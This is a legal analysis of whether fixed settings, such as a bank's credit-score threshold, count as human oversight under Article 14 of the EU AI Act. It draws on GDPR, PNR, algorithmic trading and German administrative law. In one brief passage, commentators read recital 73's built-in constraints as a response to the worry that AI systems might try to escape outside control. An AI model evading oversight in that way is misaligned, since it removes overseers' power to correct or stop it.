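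The provider's competence is a concern because so much depends on what it writes. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the Commission's proposal by asking what people must oversee, when, and who they are. She pointed to gaps in the answers and to the implications of trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. Griesel and Matschak add that a provider that picks the wrong measures, or none, directly restricts what the deployer can oversee. For example, if a bank's supplier forgot to include a way to reverse refusals, the bank can't make up for it by appointing an excellent loan officer.

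Article 14(3) therefore gives the first view some support, because limits set in advance can be oversight measures. It doesn't show that setting them is enough. The argument also applies to the bank's threshold only if the provider included the setting in its oversight plan.

### The two-person rule and what it implies for other systems

Article 14(5) sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. A lawyer for the bank could readily argue that lawmakers knew how to require individual verification and did so only for that kind of system, so they did not require it for credit scoring.

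This is a fairly convincing argument against a general duty to verify every output before it takes effect. Recital 73 supports it by describing the two-person check as an "enhanced" oversight requirement, which implies that the ordinary requirement is less demanding. The recital's reason for the special treatment is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for a person.

The inference has limits. Article 14(5) may be unusual in the number of reviewers it requires. Requiring two people to check a face match is consistent with requiring one to check some other kind of output. The rule also applies "in addition" to the measures under Article 14(3), which may include individual review where the context calls for it. Wojdyło's exam system, which could remove a student before anyone had checked the alarm, is a plausible example of such a context.

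Article 14(5) exempts the police from the two-person check where national law considers it disproportionate. An officer who receives a match must still be able to disregard it, because the exemption doesn't affect Article 14(4)(d). Similarly, the bank can argue that nobody has to confirm a refusal in advance, but it can't use Article 14(5) to show that nobody needs the power to reverse one.

The rule also addresses a special problem, so it is a weak guide to what lawmakers wanted elsewhere. Griesel and Matschak regard its scope as small, since the Act permits real-time remote identification only in narrow exceptional cases. The Czech presidency proposed a further carve-out for border control, and the adopted exemption also covers law enforcement, migration and asylum. These changes reflect negotiations about police and borders, which are unlikely to have settled how a bank must treat loan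 applicants.

### Recital 73 and constraints that the system cannot override

The recital's sentence on built-in constraints and responsiveness to the operator comes from recital 48 of the 2021 proposal. Under that sentence, "such measures", meaning the oversight measures that providers identify before marketing, should where appropriate guarantee both of these, and also that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

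The grammar supports the view that advance limits are oversight, because the constraint is one of the things an oversight measure guarantees. But a provider that supplied the constraint without the other two would have followed only part of the sentence. The adopted recital also contains a sentence, absent from the 2021 version, about mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Lawmakers would have had little reason to add it if they thought a limit could replace the overseer.

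Griesel and Matschak read the sentence on constraints as spelling out ability (d), the power to disregard or reverse an output. They also think it responds to the worry that some AI systems might try to escape outside control. On that reading, a constraint protects the overseer's power over the system and is mainly a condition for oversight.

A single constraint can both limit harm and give an employee time to find the cause. For example, the software might be unable to send more than twice the usual number of refusals in a day until an employee releases the rest. If a fault makes it refuse everyone, the lock limits how many refusals go out before the employee can investigate. A cap on loan size does less for applicants, because it mainly protects the bank's money and doesn't alert anyone to a mistaken refusal.

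A threshold is probably not an operational constraint. The recital makes more sense if a constraint is a limit on what the system may do with its results, such as the lock on refusals, whereas a threshold is part of the rule that produces those results. The 0.20 limit does constrain the scoring engine in the literal sense that the engine can't override it, but by that test every fixed instruction in the software would count as a constraint.

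Even a generous interpretation of recital 73 would give the first view little support. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital can't remove a requirement that the article contains. The five abilities remain in Article 14(4) however many constraints the provider builds into the system.

### References to the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice has received at least one set of questions on the AI Act that touches on human review, in Case C-806/24. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic method of calculating fees fell under Article 86(1), which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Sofia District Court referred the case in November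 2024.

None of the 17 questions listed in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) mentions Article 14. The fifth is whether a human, here a judge, may review an automated decision during court proceedings. The sixth is whether lawyers or senior judicial officers with high ethical standards must be involved when a company uses automated decision-making in consumer contracts. It refers to recitals 7 and 8 and to Article 95(2)(a), which concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled by October 2026.

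The bank might learn little from a judgment, even one that answered both questions. Phone billing doesn't clearly fit any of the uses in Annex III, so the Court could find that Article 86 doesn't apply and stop there. The company also hasn't assigned oversight to a judge who reviews a disputed invoice. If the Court held that judges may review automated decisions, a refused applicant might have a better chance in court, but the bank still wouldn't know whether its own loan officer must be able to reverse the refusal.

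The online platform PAI gives a second-hand account of another Bulgarian reference, C-245/25. It apparently arose from an insurance dispute and concerns whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk AI system. That question is about which systems the Act covers, so the Court could answer it without interpreting Article 14.

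## Who sets the limits, and which other duties already cover them

The bank would have to think carefully about its threshold even without Article 14, because other articles also require providers and deployers to control the system's risks. This leads to an objection to the view that limits set in advance are oversight. If choosing a threshold is enough for Article 14, then a company that complies with the other articles already complies with Article 14, which adds no requirement of its own.

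### What the other duties already cover

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. These thresholds are standards the system has to meet, such as a maximum error rate, not the score at which a bank refuses an applicant. Suppose the software company ships the loan system with a default threshold of 0.25, and its own tests show that this value excludes most of the recent immigrants who would repay. The company then has a problem under Article 9, whoever oversees the system later.

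Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the system's performance, the risks the provider knows about, and the oversight measures. If the bank may change the threshold, the instructions should include the permitted range and how changes affect the error rates.

The bank must follow those instructions under Article 26(1) and use them to monitor the system under Article 26(5). If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so the analyst may already produce the monthly charts for another regulator.

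Article 27 requires some deployers, including banks that score individual borrowers, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they must do this before deployment, update the assessment if relevant elements change, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and in November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a template. A bank could hardly describe the risk of wrongful refusals without mentioning the threshold that determines how many there are.

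The guide to Article 14 by Spain's supervisor, AESIA, shows how much the duties overlap. AESIA recommends complying with Article 14(2) through risk management under Article 9. For abilities (a) and (c), understanding the system and interpreting its output, it refers readers to its guide on transparency. For (d) and (e), overriding an output and stopping the system, it relies on human intervention, and it regards these two abilities as determining the level of human oversight. In AESIA's account, the parts of Article 14 that no other article covers are mainly training against automation bias and a person's power to override or stop the system, and they do not include the committee's choice of 0.20.

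### Risks that persist despite the other requirements

One reply to the objection relies on Article 14(2), which directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. Suppose the software company managed its risks properly, but the bank's analyst finds after launch that only 15 per cent of recent immigrants with a score of 0.25 default. The bank responds by sending recent immigrants with scores between 0.20 and 0.30 to a loan officer. It has set a new limit in advance for all later applicants, to deal with a risk that risk management missed. Counting this as oversight doesn't make Article 14 meaningless, because somebody had to monitor the system, notice the pattern and have the power to act on it.

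The reply is much weaker for the committee's original choice of threshold in January. That choice was one of the bank's measures for controlling the risks it knew about, so the risks that persist are those that remain with it in place. At a threshold of 0.20, the bank refuses 1,200 people who would have repaid, and the threshold can't also be the measure that protects them, because it is why the bank refuses them.

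Article 9 also continues to apply after launch, so the correction for recent immigrants is risk management too if the software company makes it in an update. But Article 9 binds providers, so it doesn't apply to an analyst at a bank that bought its system. If the bank built the system itself, one decision may satisfy both Articles 9 and 14, which seems harmless as long as the bank can identify who noticed the problem and who had the power to fix it.

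Article 14(2) is also limited to comparing oversight with the other requirements in its section of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). The bank's duties as a deployer are in the next section, in Articles 26 and 27, so Article 14(2) doesn't separate oversight from them. There is less need to separate them, because those duties largely put Article 14 into practice. Article 26(2) concerns the people who oversee the system, and the impact assessment under Article 27 has to describe how the bank will implement the oversight measures.

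### The people behind one threshold

The Act does not explicitly say that a deployer must oversee its system. Wojdyło, in his analysis for In Principle, calls this an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26(2) determines only who should carry out oversight if the deployer exercises it, and a provider could leave oversight measures out of its instructions. He still concludes that deployers have the duty, because Recital 66 describes human oversight as necessary to mitigate risks, the instructions must contain oversight measures that the deployer has to follow, and Article 27 presupposes that there are measures to describe. This is convincing, since requiring systems to allow oversight would achieve little if nobody had to carry it out.

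The bank must therefore decide whom to name. Suppose the software company ships the loan system with a default threshold of 0.25 and lets its customers choose any value between 0.10 and 0.30. The bank's risk committee picks 0.20, the head of consumer lending approves deployment, an analyst watches the results, and a loan officer handles complaints.

| Person | Part in the threshold | Could the bank assign oversight to them? | What they would probably still need |
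|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the software company | Sets the default and the range | Hardly, unless the bank also hires the company to watch the running system | Knowledge of the bank's applicants, and power to act at the bank |
| Member of the risk committee | Chooses 0.20 | Yes, as a named individual | Figures between meetings, and a way to act before the next one |
| Head of consumer lending | Approves deployment | Yes, if she can also withdraw the system | Training in what the scores mean, and regular reports |
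| Analyst | Watches the results | Yes | Authority to stop the system and have the threshold changed |
| Loan officer | None | Yes, for individual refusals | Time, access to the files, and power to reverse a refusal |

Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to natural persons, so it could not simply enter "the risk committee" in its records. The bank could name the chair or all the members, but each would need the necessary competence, training and authority. A member whose only power is one vote in nine has little authority of her own. The committee could solve this by letting its chair suspend the system between meetings.

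The analyst is the most natural choice because she sees what the system does. She needs to know enough statistics to tell a fault from chance variation, and to know the weaknesses described in the provider's instructions. The bank might allow her to stop the system the same day without asking anyone, and to move the threshold between 0.18 and 0.22 until the committee next meets. Without some authority of this kind, she would only be writing reports for overseers, and Article 26(2) would probably require the bank to name someone else as overseer.

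Even an analyst with these powers may be unable to reopen a refusal, so the bank should name the loan officer as an overseer too. Article 26(2) refers to overseers in the plural and does not prevent the bank from dividing the five abilities among them. The bank would have to make sure that together they have all five.

AESIA recommends training staff on the system's design, the screens they use to monitor it and the organisation's own oversight procedures, then testing whether they have understood the training. The bank might test committee members by showing them twenty anonymised refusals and asking which ones the bank should worry about.

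The bank also can't hand the task to software. Wojdyło accepts that overseers may use other automated systems, but only if a person remains aware of what the overseen system is doing. If a program adjusted the threshold every month to keep refusals at 19 per cent and nobody looked at the result, nobody would be overseeing the system, even though its threshold was adjustable.

### What a deployment approval can establish

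The Act doesn't require a deployer to sign a formal approval, but somebody at the bank has to decide that the system may start. When the head of consumer lending signs in March, she can check that, on that day, 0.20 is within the provider's range, the impact assessment is finished, and the bank has appointed and trained its overseers. She can also ask the analyst to stop the system in front of her and see whether new applications wait in a queue. This test could reveal before an emergency that the analyst lacks the necessary password.

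Her approval establishes much less about how the system will treat future applicants. Suppose the bank checks 300 scored files for data-entry errors before launch and finds none. If one file in a hundred contained such an error, the bank would still find none in about 5 per cent of samples that size (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 applicants would get a wrong score. The manager could reasonably approve the system on this evidence, but she couldn't assure a refused applicant that the applicant's own file was correct.

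The Act sets no expiry date for such an approval, so the bank has to decide what ends it. A fixed period is easy to administer, but the facts behind the approval may change sooner. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives an example of how this can happen without any action by the deployer. A hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery. Another system uses those ratings to set how readily it raises an alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The provider of the first system recalibrates it in a planned update, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may nevertheless become less reliable, because their thresholds depend on ratings that no longer mean the same thing.

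The same could happen at the bank if the software company recalibrates its scores. An unchanged setting of 0.20 may then no longer correspond to the risk the committee had in mind. The approval should lapse when a new version arrives, unless someone has checked how the update affects refusals. In an example about an insulin pump, AESIA similarly asks for special attention when a new version of the data or the model comes into use. The bank could add other events that end the approval, such as extending the system to a new loan product or losing the analyst without a replacement.

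A single approval also differs from a power to withdraw the system, which lasts as long as the system runs. The manager approves the system when she knows least about how it treats real applicants, and if she has no further role, she can't act on anything the bank learns later. Unlike an approval alone, a power to withdraw corresponds to ability (e) and lets the bank carry out its duty to suspend use under Article 26(5).

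The bank can easily create a power to withdraw that it can't use in practice. If 10,000 people apply in a month, handling their applications by hand at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, or about sixteen full-time employees. A bank that dismissed its loan officers when the system went live would have to choose between stopping most of its consumer lending and leaving a faulty system on. AESIA recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation, and mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported. A manager who signs the approval without seeing such a plan has no reason to believe she could later reverse it.

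### When changing a setting makes the bank a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system for human oversight. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this happens if the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must normally still give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing.

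Changes of purpose can be fairly clear. If the bank bought a tool for scoring companies and used it on consumers, it would probably turn a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one. If it used the loan system to price life insurance, it would move from one use listed in Annex III to another, and CERRE thinks one can assume that such a change is substantial. CERRE finds it harder to say when an expansion within one listed use is substantial. If the provider had assessed the system only for small consumer loans, for example, the bank could not be sure it was free to use the system for mortgages.

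Changing a threshold may count as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

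CERRE discusses a personnel department that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. Through the vendor's own configuration interface, the department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. It adds no code or training data, but the system's risk profile may shift. CERRE doesn't decide whether this is a substantial modification and asks for guidance on such cases. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, though the author is solely responsible for the views.)

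The range that the provider permits should settle most cases for the bank. If the provider assessed all values from 0.10 to 0.30, it foresaw a move from 0.20 to 0.25. But suppose the committee wants a threshold of 0.33, which takes account of the harm to people who are wrongly refused, and finds a way around the upper limit. The provider did not foresee this change, so the bank would have to ask whether it affects compliance. The higher threshold would reduce wrongful refusals, but more borrowers would take on loans that they cannot repay, which may harm them too.

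CERRE describes a rule of thumb from EU product law that might help the bank. A change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards and also introduces a danger, increases the risk or goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered. The bank could argue that moving to 0.33 requires no new safeguards. If it lost that argument, it would need a new conformity assessment for a system it didn't build. A cautious bank would probably stay at 0.30 and continue to refuse some people it believes it should approve.

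The software company could avoid this by permitting a wider range, but it would then have to assess how the system performs across that range. CERRE regards the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. If a company permitted everything from 0.01 to 0.99 without testing it, its customers would nominally be free to choose any value in that range, but they would have little protection if a court asked what the company had actually foreseen.

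A broad definition of substantial modification could also discourage oversight. Baum and Laux distinguish oversight from design partly by whether people can revise a setting after inspecting the results. If each revision might turn the bank into a provider, the committee would have a reason to leave a bad threshold in place. CERRE also warns that too broad a definition could stop companies from improving their systems, and thinks routine changes should generally fall outside it. It suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

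Changes to the oversight arrangements deserve more suspicion. CERRE lists them, along with changes to safety thresholds, among the changes that may affect compliance. Suppose the provider's instructions require a loan officer to review scores between 0.20 and 0.30, and the bank abolishes the review band to save on wages. The bank would breach Article 26(1) by ignoring the instructions. It might also have substantially modified the system, because the provider assumed when assessing it that a person would review those cases.

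### Official guidance and the draft European standard

AESIA's guide is the most detailed official advice on when oversight should take place. It calls human validation of each action "ex ante" and later intervention "ex post". Both happen after the system has proposed or done something, so neither term covers a committee that chose a threshold months earlier. The committee fits better under human-in-command, which AESIA wants in every case, because AESIA's description of it includes deciding how much discretion people have while the system is in use.

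AESIA also leaves the system's level of autonomy to the deployer, while the provider builds the technical means for each level. The bank thus decides in advance whether a loan officer confirms refusals or can only reverse them later, and AESIA asks it to document that decision and the related procedure. Both options let a person intervene after the bank has set the threshold, and the guide doesn't offer one in which nobody can.

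The European Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on Article 14 or Article 25 by November 2026, so the bank has no official answer to whether 0.33 would make it a provider. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. It was preparing guidelines on Article 25, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page shows that it must also produce some on substantial modification.

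The draft European standard on human oversight has a new number, prEN 18229-3. At the start of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, its title mentioned only logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, published the new oversight draft on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Older guidance, including AESIA's, still uses the old number.

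Providers that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply only once it is published in the EU's Official Journal, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). DIN's summary describes the draft standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore more likely to specify which controls the software company should build than how often the bank's committee should reconsider its threshold.

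## How other EU and national law treats rules fixed in advance

While the bank waits for a standard or a judgment on Article 14, it can look at fields where lawmakers and courts have already decided what people must still do once automated rules are in place. In these fields, police units search airline bookings for patterns that officials chose beforehand, lenders turn down people with poor credit scores, trading firms let software place orders within limits, and some German authorities issue decisions that no official has looked at.

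### Criteria for screening air passengers

The Passenger Name Record Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/681) requires airlines to send booking data to a passenger information unit, a national body that looks for links to terrorism and serious crime. The unit's software compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria that the unit has set in advance. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, which led to the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19. (CJEU is the usual abbreviation for the Court of Justice.)

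The Court said that the extent of the intrusion into passengers' rights essentially depends on the models, criteria and databases behind the automated analysis (paragraph 103, which appears in *CJEU Case C-817/19* (2022), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency). The unit must therefore aim its criteria at people it could reasonably suspect (198). It may not use criteria, even neutrally worded ones, that put a religious group, for example, at a particular disadvantage (197). The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt (200). The unit must also review them regularly and use what it has learned to reduce false positives (201).

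The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined", and the Court concluded in paragraph 194 that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court gave a more general reason in paragraph 195. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review of matches would become redundant, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

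According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), paragraph 194 is ambiguous and may allow machine learning to help set the criteria under very strict conditions. The bank's system would probably satisfy that paragraph, since its threshold changes only when the committee changes it. Paragraph 195 is more troubling for the bank, because a model can be opaque even if it never changes.

The unit must define its criteria so that they wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible, but it must "still" review every positive match individually by non-automated means (paragraph 203). It may pass a match to the police only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion (204). The police must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's (208).

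The Court's main reason was that the software necessarily makes a fairly substantial number of mistakes, because it works with unverified data and general criteria (178). *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the Court, reports that five of every six people whom the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be incorrect matches. The reviewers also work under rules fixed in advance, because the unit must give them clear and objective criteria for checking a match (206). These criteria keep practice uniform, but a person still applies them to the passenger concerned.

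Two older judgments that Biltgen discusses follow the same pattern. One is *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), which concerned the automated analysis of phone and internet metadata for national security. The Court allowed the analysis only for a strictly limited period, and only if a court or independent body could review the decision authorising it. This resembles a deployment approval with an expiry date and an outside check, which is a stronger safeguard than approval by the bank's head of consumer lending. Even so, the Court also required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against someone.

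In *Commission v Spain* (C-503/03, 2006), Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The alerts included no reasons. Someone in Germany had presumably considered each person before entering the alert, so these refusals had more human judgment behind them than a threshold does. The Court still held that Spain had to verify for itself whether the two were a genuine and sufficiently serious threat.

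The argument from error rates applies strongly to the bank, because 63 per cent of the people it refuses at a threshold of 0.20 would have repaid. But a reviewer can often clear a passenger by checking a date of birth or a passport number, whereas a loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay. Review would catch the clerk's data-entry error, but most of the good customers the bank refuses would look just like the people who default.

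The legal basis is also different. Article 6(5) of the directive explicitly requires the individual review, and the Court interpreted it in light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such general requirement, which if anything strengthens the inference from the two-person rule in Article 14(5). Screening every air passenger for terrorism is also more intrusive than scoring people who have asked for a loan. The bank therefore can't infer from *Ligue des droits humains* that it must read every refusal, only that choosing a threshold well will not excuse it from whatever later review Article 14 does require, since the Court imposed both duties on the same unit for the same passengers.

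### Credit scores and cut-offs under Article 22 GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under Article 22(3), when the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

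The leading case is the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), C-634/21. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions (paragraph 16).

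The CJEU examined three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person (43). It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a probability that someone will repay (46). The processing was automated (47). As for the effect, the German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases (48). The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit (50).

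The ruling closed a gap that may still be open under the AI Act, similar to the one in the Commission's example of a credit agency that sends scores to a separate lender. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would not have had to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score (23).

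Somebody at the lender must have decided how poor a score would lead to refusal. The Court did not discuss that choice or rule on whether it counted as human involvement, but its reasoning makes it hard to argue that it did. According to another commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. A fixed cut-off is what gives a score such weight in the lender's decision. The more strictly the bank's software applies the 0.20 threshold, the easier it is to show that Article 22 covers the result. The committee's choice of threshold therefore looks more like evidence that the decision was automated than a defence against that claim.

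The most recent official guidance to address this point directly comes from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It revised its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 after a change in UK law, which now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that designing or building a system does not alone count as meaningful involvement. Design happens long before the system makes decisions about real people, so it can't directly influence or alter a specific outcome. The person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed, and must have the authority to change it.

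Under this guidance, the bank's committee would fail however carefully it worked. A loan officer who read one refusal in twenty would also fail, though Wojdyło would probably accept that arrangement under Article 14 for outputs that the bank can reverse. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. For example, it sees no meaningful human involvement where a bank sets credit limits automatically from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

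However, the same chapter contains the best argument for the committee, which is that a system does not make a decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop made the decision. The bank could argue that comparing a score with 0.20 is just as mechanical.

This works for some of the bank's settings. If its software rejects every application for more than 10,000 euros, the committee has decided that the bank doesn't make such loans, and the system applies that decision without evaluating the applicant. It doesn't work for the threshold, because the committee chose how much risk the bank would accept, but the system compares that limit with its own assessment of how risky each applicant is. The ICO contrasts the card example with a lettings platform that analyses people's rental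 history, payments and behaviour and then allows or blocks a lease, which the ICO does regard as a decision by the system.

*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report on automated recruitment, applies the same approach to scores that rank job applicants. Recruiters set the weights for qualities such as adaptability, and specialists help configure the models. The ICO does not think setting weights and configuring models is enough on its own. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers.

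In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager can see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. She studies the greens, reviews some of the ambers and glances at the reds before she rejects them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one. It would probably treat the bank's review band the same way. Applicants within the band would get a human decision if the loan officer really weighed their files, while those above it would get an automated one. A single process can therefore produce both human and automated decisions, and the thresholds determine which applicants get which.

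This is UK guidance, which the ICO put out for consultation as a draft. The ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will inform a statutory code of practice. UK law now permits many solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the CJEU reads the EU's Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle (52). The EU's own guidelines were revised in February 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities. They require involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, and they warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement. They don't discuss cut-offs, but a committee that never sees the applicant's data can hardly meet the requirement to consider it.

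An arrangement can fail under Article 22 and still be oversight under Article 14, because the two articles have different requirements. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22 is commonly read as requiring a person to have a constitutive role in each decision, whereas they regard oversight under Article 14 as corrective. They also argue that setting limits in advance can never make a person causally necessary to a particular decision, because it affects the process that produces all decisions. This explains why setting the threshold does not count as human involvement in a refusal, but it leaves open whether setting it is part of overseeing the system.

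### Limits and live monitoring in algorithmic trading

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which governs investment firms that trade by algorithm, relies on advance settings more heavily than data protection law does, because nobody can approve each order when a computer sends hundreds a second. It contains close equivalents of the bank's deployment approval, scope of use and thresholds.

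Article 5 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment and any substantial update of a trading algorithm. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. Article 15 adds controls on each order, such as price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy may repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

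These limits can stop a faulty algorithm faster than a trader could. Suppose a fault makes an algorithm send 200 buy orders a second for shares, each order worth 10,000 euros. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds (Article 16). If the trader needs another ten seconds to understand the alert and react, the algorithm will have sent 3,000 orders worth 30 million euros. A position limit of 1 million euros would have stopped it after half a second.

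The regulation still requires live supervision. While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the risk management function or another risk control function that doesn't answer to the trader (Article 16). The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality", Article 12). Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does (Article 2). The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market (Article 14), much as the AI Act requires that a system can be halted in a safe state.

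The limits guard against foreseen dangers that unfold too quickly for a person to stop, and the trader handles the rest. For example, an algorithm can stay within every limit while buying and selling the same share all afternoon at a small loss. A trader can notice this and stop it, although the kill function does not undo completed trades.

The regulation even lets a designated person authorise an order that a control has blocked but the firm still wants to send. The risk management function must verify the order first, and the authorisation must be temporary, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The loan officer overrides a refusal because it may be unfair to the applicant, whereas the trading firm must treat any departure from its limits as a danger.

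This regime best supports the intermediate view, since it combines approval and limits with continuous supervision of the system and hardly any review of single outputs. It is a good model for the electricity network that has to disconnect a line within a fraction of a second. It suits lending less well, because a loan refusal harms an identifiable person who could have explained her circumstances, and the decision can usually wait a day. The regulation protects orderly markets, where a bad order rarely harms anyone in that way.

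### Discretion exercised in advance in German administrative law

German administrative lawyers have argued about nearly the same question the bank faces. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice between several lawful results. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is freedom to judge whether a vague legal condition applies, with only limited review by the courts.

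If the law fixes a fee of 30 euros for registering a vehicle, a computer can charge it, provided some rule allows this. If the law says that an authority "may" waive a late fee, the computer may not decide alone under section 35a. It is disputed whether officials can avoid this limit by making the choice beforehand. Suppose a town decides to waive the fee for anyone who is late for the first time and by less than a week, and has this rule programmed into the computer. Arguably, the officials have already exercised their discretion and the computer only applies their decision.

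German administrative law lends the argument some support. German authorities have long issued internal guidelines on how staff should use their discretion, and courts accept these in ordinary cases. The constitutional principle of equal treatment generally obliges an authority to follow its own established practice. An official who applied the town's guideline to a routine case would reach the same result as the program, though probably less consistently. Sometimes the circumstances leave only one lawful result, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero, and then there is arguably nothing left to decide.

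Opponents reply that guidelines bind officials only in typical cases. Their concern is again individual justice, and here a statute supports it. Section 40 of the same act requires an authority to use its discretion in line with the purpose of the power, so an official must notice when a case is unusual and depart from the guideline. For example, if a resident pays three weeks late because she was in hospital, an official who reads her letter can waive the fee. The program cannot take the hospital stay into account, because it has a field only for the number of days.

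The wording of section 35a also favours the opponents. It requires that no discretion exists. Whether discretion exists depends on the law that gives the authority its power, and the town can't change that law by writing a program. Every automated decision applies rules that somebody programmed earlier. If programming a rule used up the discretion, automating a decision would always satisfy the condition, so the condition would exclude nothing. The same difficulty arises for the view that choosing a threshold satisfies Article 14, since somebody chooses the settings of every system.

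As a compromise, the town could let the program decide typical cases and send unusual ones to an official. It would then have to specify in advance what makes a case unusual, and escalation triggers have the same weakness. German law partly solves this problem without relying on the program's author. Under section 24(1), an authority that uses automatic means must consider relevant facts that a person reports if the automated procedure would not otherwise have picked them up. The town would therefore have to consider the hospital stay if the resident reported it.

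Other German statutes limit automated decisions differently. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) lets tax offices issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and a taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field of the return. Section 88(5) requires tax offices that use automated risk management to have officials check a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, a selection that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an unusual case looks like. Officials must also be able to select further cases themselves. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code similarly allows automated decisions on benefits unless something about the case calls for an official, and contains no reference to discretion.

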